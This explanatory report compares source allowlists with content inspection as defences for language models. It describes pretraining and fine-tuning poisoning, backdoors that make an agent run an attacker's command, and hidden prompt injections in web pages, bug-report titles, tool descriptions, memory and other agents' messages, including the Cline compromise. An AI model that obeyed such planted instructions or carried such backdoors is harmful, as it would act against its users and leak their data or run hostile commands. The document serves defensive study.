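# Source allowlists and content inspection: two ways of limiting what AI models read

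## What models read and two ways to limit it

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces new text in response to the text it receives. At both stages, much of the text comes from people the model's developer doesn't know. Anyone who can supply text at either stage has some influence over what the model does. That influence matters more when the model works as an agent, meaning that it takes actions over several steps using tools such as a browser, an email account or a code runner.

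Developers have two main ways of keeping harmful text away from a model. A source allowlist admits text from approved sources and refuses everything else by default. Content inspection examines each text and admits or rejects it based on what it contains. A third approach lets the model read almost anything but attaches integrity labels, which record how far to trust the sources of each piece of data. It uses these labels to limit the effects of doubtful text.

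### Where text enters

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses text that developers collect mostly from the public web. This exposes models to data poisoning, in which an attacker places text in the training data to give the finished model a behaviour the attacker wants. Often the behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so ordinary testing tends to miss it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

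Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to cause a worse harm than gibberish. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, then trained the model to act as a command-line agent using only clean data. Their trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user might type innocently. On 92.7% of test requests with such a path, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. On ordinary tasks, it performed about as well as an unpoisoned model. The attack used far more poisoned text than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used, but some attacks still succeeded with one two-hundredth as much, roughly the amount of text in those 250 documents.

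Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, is also open to poisoning, sometimes in ways that are hard to see. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 harmless lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael. The copy learned to link German with Michael's name because the added lists gave it a contrast between him and other users.

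After training, many systems look up documents when a question arrives and paste them into the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A false statement in one of those documents can be enough to make the answer wrong. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one false document per question. A typical one might claim that newly catalogued studio contracts show that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*. The models adopted the planted claim in 61% to 91% of answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. The models were small, and two of the three collections held 200 genuine passages or fewer, so the false documents had few genuine ones to compete with. The rates were lowest on the largest collection.

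Web pages also contain falsehoods, but their more distinctive hazard is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it reads, against its user's wishes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace the weakness to the way agents store the developer's instructions, the user's request and the output of every tool in one running context. Separators mark where each part begins, but the model processes the whole context as a single sequence, so it can treat a stranger's text as if it came from the user.

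Such instructions are already on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,400 cases. Around 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Many were closer to pranks or protests than to theft, and the most common template asked for random numbers. The 13 models the researchers tested complied at most 8% of the time. But in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

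A tool can return hostile text from an ordinary source such as a bug report. In February 2026 an attacker wrote an instruction into the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding tool. A bot that sorted incoming reports read the title and followed the instruction, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), and the attacker obtained the credentials for publishing Cline. About 4,000 people downloaded the altered release, which installed a second AI agent without asking. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline described that agent as non-malicious and revoked the stolen credential the same day. A tool's description can also carry hostile instructions, since the agent loads it before any work begins. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) calls this "tool poisoning", though by the definitions above it is prompt injection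 and involves no training.

Many assistants also store facts about the user, and text that gets into this memory can outlast the conversation. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents and web pages to make assistants save invented facts about their users. GPT-5.5 did so up to 99.8% of the time. Businesses have tried something similar for advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts that 31 companies had hidden behind links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons to make readers' assistants remember the companies as trusted sources or recommend them.

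The last entry point is other agents' messages. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes cross-agent injection, in which one compromised agent puts instructions into messages that other agents read. Suppose a research agent reads a web page containing a malicious instruction and copies it into its summary. The agent that books the travel then receives that instruction from inside its own system.

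### Two decision rules

Let *d* be a document, *s*(*d*) its source and *W* the set of approved sources. The allowlist rule is:

admit *d* if *s*(*d*) ∈ *W*

For inspection, let *f*(*d*) be a harm score and *t* a threshold that the operator chooses:

admit *d* if *f*(*d*) < *t*

The score may come from a list of forbidden phrases, from a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories), or from another language model.

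Either rule can reject a harmless text (a false positive) or admit a harmful one (a false negative). Lowering *t* reduces false negatives but increases false positives, sometimes by more. In the Common Crawl archive of web pages, the keyword search by Khodayari and colleagues flagged 27,860 passages, of which only 12,075 were injections. The rest were harmless uses of the same phrases, for example in tutorials or in news articles about prompt injection. An allowlist makes the same two errors when it rejects a harmless page on an unlisted site or admits a corrupted page on a listed one.

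Suppose a customer asks an AI agent why her router keeps dropping its connection, and the agent opens the manufacturer's help page. The page explains how to reset the router, but it also contains an instruction, invisible in a browser, for AI systems to forward the customer's recent emails to an outside address.

The allowlist rule depends only on where the page comes from. If the manufacturer's site is in *W*, the page goes through, even if the hidden line is removed or ten more like it are added. Inspection scores the page's words, regardless of who published them. A good scorer may well catch the line about emails, but it also has to let through "hold down the reset button for ten seconds", because a support page consists largely of instructions. Now suppose that a stranger copies the page to a site outside *W*, removes the hidden line and changes the helpline number to his own. The allowlist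 blocks that page, but inspection has little chance of catching it, since one telephone number looks much like another.

Inspection also depends on examining the same text that the model will read. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth found only in the file's extractable text. Both assistants solved all six. A teacher checking the printed page, or a filter working from a picture of it, would have approved the quiz without seeing the sixth question.

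Each rule's input has another weakness. The score *f*(*d*) takes one document at a time, but the backdoor in the number-list experiment came from a mixture of lists that were each harmless alone. The source *s*(*d*) assumes that a document has one source, but web pages often have several. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, site operators had placed about 81%, outside contributors such as job advertisers about 18%, and commenters and other users about 2%. Microsoft warns that an assistant that treats a site as authoritative may treat its comment section the same way. The line on the router page could have come from an employee, an intruder or a customer with a forum account, and *s*(*d*) would be the same in each case.

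### Hashes, signatures and certificates

An allowlist needs a reliable way to establish *s*(*d*), because anyone can type a company's name at the top of a page. A text's provenance is the record of where it came from, who wrote it and what has altered it since. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists hashes, digital signatures and certificates among methods for checking that a document is authentic and intact.

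A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a sound formula, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. Anyone who already has the correct hash can therefore check whether a copy is exact, but the hash does not reveal who made the file.

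A digital signature fills that gap. The publisher generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. It signs a document by combining the document's hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches both the document and the key. The check fails if someone alters the document or signs it with a different key.

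The reader still has to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a key to a name or a permission, and a certificate authority is an organisation whose signature on certificates others accept. If the reader's device does not recognise the authority, it looks for another certificate that confirms the authority's key, and repeats this until it reaches a root authority, whose key the maker of the device or browser installed in advance. Engineers call this a chain of trust, and the list of roots is itself an allowlist. A thief who copies a publisher's private key can make forgeries that pass every check until someone revokes the certificate, which means withdrawing trust from it before it expires. Websites use chains of trust, and so do vehicles that exchange safety messages by radio.

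The agent's browser confirms that it has reached the manufacturer's site and that nobody changed the router page on its way across the network. These checks work as designed, but they don't catch the hidden line because it was already in the page when it left the server.

### Four meanings of "trusted"

Much confusion about allowlists comes from the word "trusted", which can mean that a text's sender is known, that nobody has altered the text, that it is true, or that a model may follow instructions in it. Authentication checks the first two.

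It does not help with the third. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two papers about it on a preprint server, a site for research that has not yet been peer-reviewed. At least one paper contained a statement that it was made up. By that April, as Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts, Copilot and Gemini were describing the condition as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. The server had delivered the team's files unaltered. Accurately naming a page's author doesn't help much either. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes publishing an article on his own website that ranked him first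 among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours.

A text can pass on the other three questions and still fail on the question of orders. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied sellers who control only the material about their own product. The sellers falsified no facts about the product and had no access to the customer's private information. They added generic directions telling the customer's agent to keep the product in view, connect it to the customer's needs and offer help with adopting it. Across three test environments, these directions raised the share of simulated customers who accepted the product by 77, 47 and 34 percentage points on average. Real customers may be harder to steer. Whatever the size of the effect, a seller's right to publish a description does not include a right to direct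 the buyer's agent.

Whether a model should follow instructions in a text also depends on who is asking and for what. The customer's agent should follow the router page's instructions for changing settings if she asked it to repair the connection, but not if she asked only for a summary. Neither rule takes her request into account, because *s*(*d*) and *f*(*d*) depend only on the document.

### The same choice before language models

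Computer security faced a similar choice about programs. Antivirus software blocks programs it recognises as bad, whereas an application allowlist lets only those it recognises as good run. In *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) judged that allowlists could be significantly more effective against unknown malicious software, since attackers were increasingly tailoring their programs to each target. But allowlists need upkeep. Every software update changes a program's hash, so an outdated list of hashes will block legitimate updates. Listing publishers instead of individual files takes less work, but it also admits a trusted publisher's old versions with known security holes, and the guide warns that the assumption behind this approach "may be faulty". It strongly recommended allowlists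 for specialised high-risk machines but considered them generally impractical for home and small-office computers that nobody manages centrally. The US National Security Agency's *Application Whitelisting Trifold* similarly notes that allowlists don't need daily definition updates but do need regular maintenance.

It is harder to list text for a model than to list programs. An organisation can record the hash of each program it uses, but a news site changes by the hour and an agent may need a page nobody has seen before. In practice, the organisation has to list sources and accept whatever they publish next.

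Email is the closer precedent. Under sender authentication, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail and adds a digital signature to each message, which lets the receiving server detect many forgeries. Spam filters score the message itself, including its wording, links and attachments. Large mail providers use both, because a spammer can pass authentication by registering his own domain and signing every message correctly.

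## The case for reading only trusted sources

An attacker whose text fails a filter can rewrite it and try again, and language models have made rewriting quick and easy. Rewriting doesn't get text past an allowlist, because the source stays the same. The attacker has to get the text onto an approved source instead, which may mean stealing a password or just finding an open comment box.

The same property protects against attacks that nobody has seen before. A filter's designers have to anticipate, at least roughly, what harmful text looks like, whereas an allowlist keeps out a page from an unlisted site without anyone having to recognise the attack.

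People who favour allowlists also value being able to check a decision afterwards. An entry on a list can record who approved a source, when and why, which is easier to dispute than a classifier's score of 0.43. If the source turns out to be bad, the operator can delete the entry and search the logs for every answer that drew on it. Sedgewick and colleagues describe a similar use of program allowlists, in which a security team hashes the malicious files after an infection and looks for matches on its other machines. Each source also has a publisher who can answer for it.

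### Biba's integrity model

The theory behind this position dates from the 1970s, when US military computer security mostly concerned secrets and its rules governed who could read what. In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, Kenneth Biba addressed the neglected problem of sabotage. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes that many programs need to read. Very few people should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency.

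Biba distinguished direct sabotage, such as overwriting that database, from indirect sabotage, in which a program goes wrong because it uses data or code that someone malicious supplied. He compared direct sabotage to a knife attack and indirect sabotage to poison in food. Data poisoning and prompt injection are both forms of indirect sabotage.

His model has subjects (running programs) and objects (files and other stores of information), and gives each an integrity level, written *il*. The levels in his examples are C, S and TS, for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, with C the lowest. Despite the names, they rank information by the damage that tampering could do. Under the strict integrity policy, a subject *s* may:

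read *o* only if *il*(*s*) ≤ *il*(*o*)

write to *o* only if *il*(*o*) ≤ *il*(*s*)

Suppose a program *s*₁ reads *o*₁ and then writes to *o*₂. The write rule gives *il*(*o*₂) ≤ *il*(*s*₁) and the read rule gives *il*(*s*₁) ≤ *il*(*o*₁), so *il*(*o*₂) ≤ *il*(*o*₁). If a second program reads *o*₂ and writes to *o*₃, the same argument gives *il*(*o*₃) ≤ *il*(*o*₂). Information therefore never reaches an object with a higher integrity level than the one it started from, however long the chain. The proof doesn't depend on the content of the information, so it holds for any wording.

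Biba's low-water-mark policy permits reading from a lower level but brings the reader down to match:

*il′*(*s*) = min(*il*(*s*), *il*(*o*))

His ring policy lets a program read anything without losing its level, and bans only writing upwards. To compare the three, suppose that an internet provider runs a support agent at level S. The agent can reach the provider's master configuration (TS), a customer's router settings (S) and a public forum post (C), and it tries these steps in order:

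| Step | Strict integrity | Low-water mark | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the master configuration (TS) | Allowed | Allowed; agent stays at S | Allowed |
| Read the forum post (C) | Refused | Allowed; agent drops to C | Allowed; agent stays at S |
| Change the router settings (S) | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Change the master configuration (TS) | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Biba acknowledged the drawbacks of these policies. Strict integrity denies a program access to many objects. The low-water mark has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a single read of doubtful data can lock a program out of files it needs, and only restarting the program restores its level. The ring policy is more flexible, but it leaves each program to check what it reads, which amounts to content inspection, and it gives weaker assurance against indirect sabotage. Biba also described a variant that blocks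 nothing and only records, for each file, the lowest level of information that could have gone into it.

An allowlist is the strict policy with two levels, approved and unapproved, and the model at the approved level. The guarantee holds only if someone assigns the levels correctly, as the MITRE report acknowledges, and if the system worked properly to begin with. A model pretrained on the public web hardly meets the second condition. Under the low-water-mark rule, it would already be at the level of the worst page in its training data before it opened any document for a user. An allowlist applied after training can keep out new harmful text, but it can't raise that level.

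### From programs to text

Program allowlists give some idea of the work involved. Sedgewick and colleagues advise organisations to start in audit mode, which lets everything run and logs it, before blocking anything. They warn that a list needs dedicated staff and that some users will get around it if they easily can. Administrators can save effort by letting a chosen update service add files to the list automatically, though they then have to trust that service. Sedgewick and colleagues add that a high-maintenance list may still be cheaper in the long run if it prevents more incidents, which are also expensive to clean up.

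The simplest allowlist for a language model is a list of approved domains. It limits which sites the model can read, but those sites can change their text at any time. The list checks a site's real address, so copying a trusted outlet's logo is not enough to pass. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never run it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video impersonating the magazine. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian use of this tactic against the West rose by 850% in a year. A domain check would not accept the video as Le Point's, although an approved site could still repeat the story.

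A hashed snapshot protects training text from later tampering. The developer records the hash of every file in the collection and refuses to train if any file no longer matches. But the snapshot also preserves any poison that was there when the developer took it. Sedgewick and colleagues likewise warn that anyone who builds a list of approved programs by scanning a machine should start with a clean machine, or the list may approve malware.

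A developer who uses a licensed or curated corpus decides in advance who supplies the text or how it is selected. Under a licence, a named party is also answerable for the text. But these corpora contain far less text than the open web, so many developers instead start with a web collection and remove known bad sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports filtering out domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites. A blocklist takes less effort than an allowlist, but it admits any source not listed, so a propagandist can get past it by registering a new domain.

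An approved retrieval collection limits which documents, such as a hospital's own treatment guidelines, a model can look up when it answers. If one of them proves wrong, the operator can withdraw it and the next answer will not draw on it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, points out that an operator can block a domain when a chatbot searches the web, but that removing text the model has already learned from during training requires expensive retraining.

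DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Its conclusion that they would almost certainly skew future models goes beyond its evidence. Common Crawl had also stored nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get Meta's Llama 3.1 to reproduce any of them. DFRLab also cites the 250-document poisoning result, but making a model produce gibberish is very different from changing its account of a war. Still, Llama completed one article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, so some propaganda gets through developers' filters.

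### Propaganda that reads like news

Propaganda sites are a good test for allowlists because their articles often look like ordinary reporting. When NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked Microsoft's Copilot how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Copilot cited an article with the false figure of eight million. A reader couldn't tell from the number that the article was propaganda, but could tell from its publisher, AmigoNews.net, which belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites that the French government identified.

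The Pravda network is much larger. By 28 October 2026, the Finnish company CheckFirst had collected more than 15 million articles from 88 of the network's websites in 47 languages, and the network was adding about 18,000 a day (Nelly P., 2026, *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*). It copies all its articles from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging service Telegram. In July 2025, the EU sanctioned TigerWeb, a company that French investigators had linked to the network.

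Few people seem to read these sites. The Decoder noted that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, and some researchers suspect that the sites are written for AI models to read, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots, when asked about 15 of the network's false stories, repeated them in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the figure and the explanation. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions or its scoring rules, had chosen obscure questions, and had included in its figure some answers that flagged a claim as false. In their own test, four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 questions. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. All 34 came in reply to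 narrow questions on details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers blamed "data voids", topics on which reliable pages are scarce, and found little sign that the network had manipulated the models. Their study was also small, and they asked every question in English on a single day.

Later tests have found different rates. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which covers false news claims in general, found that 11 chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time in January. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers about claims from one Russian outlet under EU sanctions. About one in six supported or amplified the claims and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження*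 (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Much of the variation probably comes from the choice of questions and the scoring. NPR, for instance, counted muddled answers as failures, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that supported the falsehood.

An allowlist would keep out a Pravda page whether a chatbot cites it because the network flooded the web or because nobody else had covered the topic, so the case for allowlists depends little on which explanation is right. If anything, data voids, or topics with little coverage, strengthen the case for refusing unknown sites by default. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published a single page on each of 56 thinly covered topics and asked three chatbots about them. The planted material appeared in 31% of answers, and in 42% when the page was on an established site or on a new one that the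 researchers had submitted to search engines. Only about a quarter of the answers that used it carried a warning. A blocklist would not have stopped the new sites, since nobody had any reason to list them.

However, blocking a publisher does not block its claims. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda pages in the study by Alyukov and colleagues, only four used them to support a falsehood. The study's other 17 false answers may have drawn on different pages or on the models' training, so banning the network's domains might not have changed them.

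Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, found a similar gap in search results. Trained readers judged whether 2,183 results in nine languages supported common Russian propaganda narratives, and 18% did. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of these, because mainstream outlets carried such material too. The best language model did better by reading the text, with an F1 score of 0.73. (F1 combines the share of flagged pages that were truly supportive with the share of supportive pages that the model flagged, and a perfect score is 1.)

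An allowlist that included mainstream newspapers would admit the same articles. Its defenders can reply that it should. One of the narratives was that sanctions on Russia mainly hurt Europe's economy, which a newspaper columnist may argue openly and readers may dispute. Even the trained readers agreed only moderately about which pages supported a narrative. The reply is reasonable if the aim is to keep out covert operators, but defenders who make it must accept that an allowlist can't keep out a message.

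### Large publishers and unknown ones

The main objection to allowlists is that they favour well-known publishers. Whoever compiles the list will think of the BBC before a retired engineer's site about old routers, even if the engineer is right more often on that subject. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that he had seen chatbots find a Turkish-language debunking of a conspiracy theory, the only one that existed. A list compiled by English-speaking staff would probably have excluded it.

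NewsGuard's audits suggest that chatbots avoided many errors in 2024 by declining to answer, but also withheld many useful answers. Figures quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* show that in August 2024 chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of cases and declined to answer in 31%. A year later they repeated false claims in 35% of cases and never declined. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise in false claims to chatbots answering more questions and gaining access to the web. The share of responses that neither repeated the false claim nor declined to answer also rose, from 51% to 65%.

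For program allowlists, Sedgewick and colleagues describe graylists, which hold items not yet judged good or bad until a user or administrator decides. As a compromise, an operator could treat unknown websites the same way, which would give the engineer's site a route onto the list. But review takes time, and a breaking news page may be out of date before anyone approves it.

Reputation services are faster because they judge a new item by its publisher's record, but they bring back some of the bias towards established publishers. They also give attackers a reason to buy old domains. Guerra and colleagues note that such domains are scarcer and more expensive than new ones, so a reputation rule would at least raise the price of an attack.

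How much the objection matters depends on the task. A hospital assistant that answers only from approved guidelines loses little by ignoring the rest of the web, but a general search assistant loses a great deal, since its users will often ask about subjects that no listed publisher has covered. For those subjects, Alyukov and colleagues recommend more support for journalism and academic research, so that there are reliable sources to find.

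## The case for inspecting content

An allowlist can admit a harmful page from an approved source and block the best available answer because its source is unknown. People who favour inspection want to base the decision on the text itself, since that is what the model reads.

Respectable sites carry bad material more often than their reputations would lead one to expect. King's College London's *Researchers recommend how to tackle vaccine misinformation* (2026) describes a flawed analysis that linked vaccination to chronic illness. No journal had published it and no independent reviewer had checked it. It still appeared on a US Senate committee's website as a submission to a hearing, so an allowlist that includes US government sites would admit it.

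Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. The altered version of Cline came out under the project's own name. According to *Canary*, a description of an inspection system by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, the altered version matched the previous one except for an added line that ran a command during installation. Anyone comparing the two versions could have seen that line, even though the publisher was the same.

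Fields with much stronger authentication still inspect content. Browsers warn about dangerous sites that hold valid certificates, and vehicle networks check whether correctly signed messages are physically plausible.

### Filters for training text

The filters that need the least computation apply fixed rules, such as rejecting any page that contains a listed phrase. Quality filters score how closely a page resembles text that developers already consider good, and keep the pages with high scores. This improves a collection overall, but a well-written paper on a dangerous virus would probably score highly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) started from a web collection that had already passed a quality filter, and still built separate filters for hazardous biology.

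Their first stage used a list of keywords. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, and the researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, leaving 6,178. They treated any document containing at least two of these terms as suspect, which was about 8% of the web documents.

The second stage was a classifier, a program that learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless which patterns of words predict the label. It then estimates the probability that each new document is harmful. O'Brien and colleagues used about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the hazardous ones were scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite these as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge elsewhere. Building both stages and running them over all the training text took less than 1% as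 much computation as training the model.

A third method uses a general-purpose language model to judge whether a document breaks a written policy. It needs no labelled examples but costs far more per document. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared the methods at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On test documents that language models had written, a judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller trained classifier reached 0.94.

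Running the judge on the whole training collection would have taken too much compute, so the team tried it as a second step after the small classifier. With that step added, filtering slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. The team suspects that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A filter's score on artificial test examples is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on the web.

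### Moving the threshold

The F1 score combines a filter's recall, the share of harmful texts that it flags, with its precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. It missed very little, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Its terms included "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", so a news story about vaccination could easily contain two of them.

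The classifier recovered much of this harmless text. In the final stage of training, which used a higher proportion of scientific text, the keyword list alone removed 9.4% of documents. When the classifier reviewed the documents it flagged, the filter removed only 5.0%. The researchers still set a strict threshold because they preferred losing harmless text to admitting hazardous text. They discarded a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% probability of being hazardous.

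Chen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds. At the one they chose, the model's accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Its other abilities showed no significant loss. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the target.

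False positives matter more when harmful text is rare. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, its precision is 99%. If only 10 documents in 10,000 are harmful, the filter will flag about 10 harmful documents and 100 harmless ones, so its precision falls to 9%. A developer with plenty of training text can discard those 100 harmless documents, but an agent's user may need one of them.

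Removing smaller pieces of text is one way to lose less. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens (words or parts of words) and kept the rest of each document. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did.

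The advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, a model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

### Hazardous biology from good journals

*Deep Ignorance* gives the clearest example of filtering that can't be done by source. Its labelled examples included 24,453 papers on hazardous topics and 66,360 on general biology, all from PubMed, the US government's database of medical research. An allowlist can only admit both sets or exclude both, because it approves or rejects PubMed as a whole.

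O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same amount of text but with different filtering. They then asked the models questions about weapons-related biology from a public test whose designers had left out the most sensitive information. Because models can often guess the right option from its wording, the researchers removed questions that other models had answered from the options alone. They also used a second version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. They used MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, to measure what else the models had lost.

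| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options not shown together | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list, with classifier review in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the biology questions. Both filters brought the model's score close to that level when it could not compare the options, and the model lost almost no general knowledge with the filter that included classifier review.

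The ignorance also proved hard to reverse, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can download and retrain them. The researchers trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous papers, and the models still resisted regaining the knowledge. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much retraining in absolute terms, and they think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding enough good material.

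The filter doesn't affect what the model reads after training. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so an agent with a search tool could look up much of what the filter removed. Filtering also seems less useful against general tendencies such as toxic language. The researchers suggest that it works best on precise knowledge found in relatively few documents.

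Removing hazardous knowledge from a model also takes it away from people with good reasons to want it, such as vaccine researchers. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the hazardous text and training the model to use that knowledge only when a special marker is present. The operator's software adds the marker at the start of the model's reply, where users cannot insert it through their messages. Someone still has to identify the text to mark, and anyone who gets around the marker can still get the knowledge.

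### Checking claims against a knowledge base

Information about hazardous biology is dangerous because it is accurate, so detecting medical misinformation requires a different check that compares the claims in a text with what is known.

Alber and colleagues at New York University tested such a check in a study published in Nature Medicine in January 2025. They chose 60 medical topics in the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. TechSpot reports that they replaced some of the genuine text with convincing misinformation written by GPT-3.5. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training data, yet the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

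The researchers' defence used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the condition it treats. Their program picks out the medical terms in a model's answer and checks the answer's claims about them against the graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but nearly one flag in five was a false alarm (81.3% precision). NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, says the check works with any model and runs on consumer hardware.

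This check screened the answers of a model that had already been trained on poisoned data. The result is good evidence that inspection can limit the harm from a poisoned model, but it doesn't show that the same check could filter poisoned text out of training data. A long article makes many more claims than a short answer, so the same error rate per claim would produce more false alarms.

Supporters of allowlists can cite the same study. About 27% of the medical concepts in the training data came from unmoderated web sources, where an attacker could most easily plant text. Excluding those sources would have kept out any text planted there, but not the outdated treatments that, according to TechSpot, are still in PubMed.

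A knowledge base can also consist of ordinary documents. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that drafts an answer, splits it into single facts and tests each one against newly retrieved passages. It rewrites any fact that fails and checks it again, for up to three rounds, before reassembling the answer. Splitting the answer helps because a check of the whole could miss a single error, such as a wrong dose, when the other statements are true.

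Both methods depend on the quality of the reference. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* notes that knowledge graphs are costly to maintain and may lag behind medical practice. Someone also has to choose their sources, so checking for truth still relies partly on a list of trusted sources, though a short list can be used to check text from anywhere.

### Inspecting what an agent reads

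Agents need inspection that works during a task. A common precaution is to put quotation marks or tags around a web page and tell the agent not to obey anything inside them. GitHub Next considers this useful but insufficient, because the same model reads the warning and the hostile text together.

The Canary system screens text before the agent reads it. Three inexpensive models with no tools each check the text against a written policy and may answer only "harmful" or "harmless". The text goes through if at least two models call it harmless, and an unclear result blocks it.

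The policy can change with the task. GitHub Next gives the example of a software update that adds an installation script and a note telling automated reviewers to call the update safe. A policy on prompt injection covers the note, while one on malicious software covers the script.

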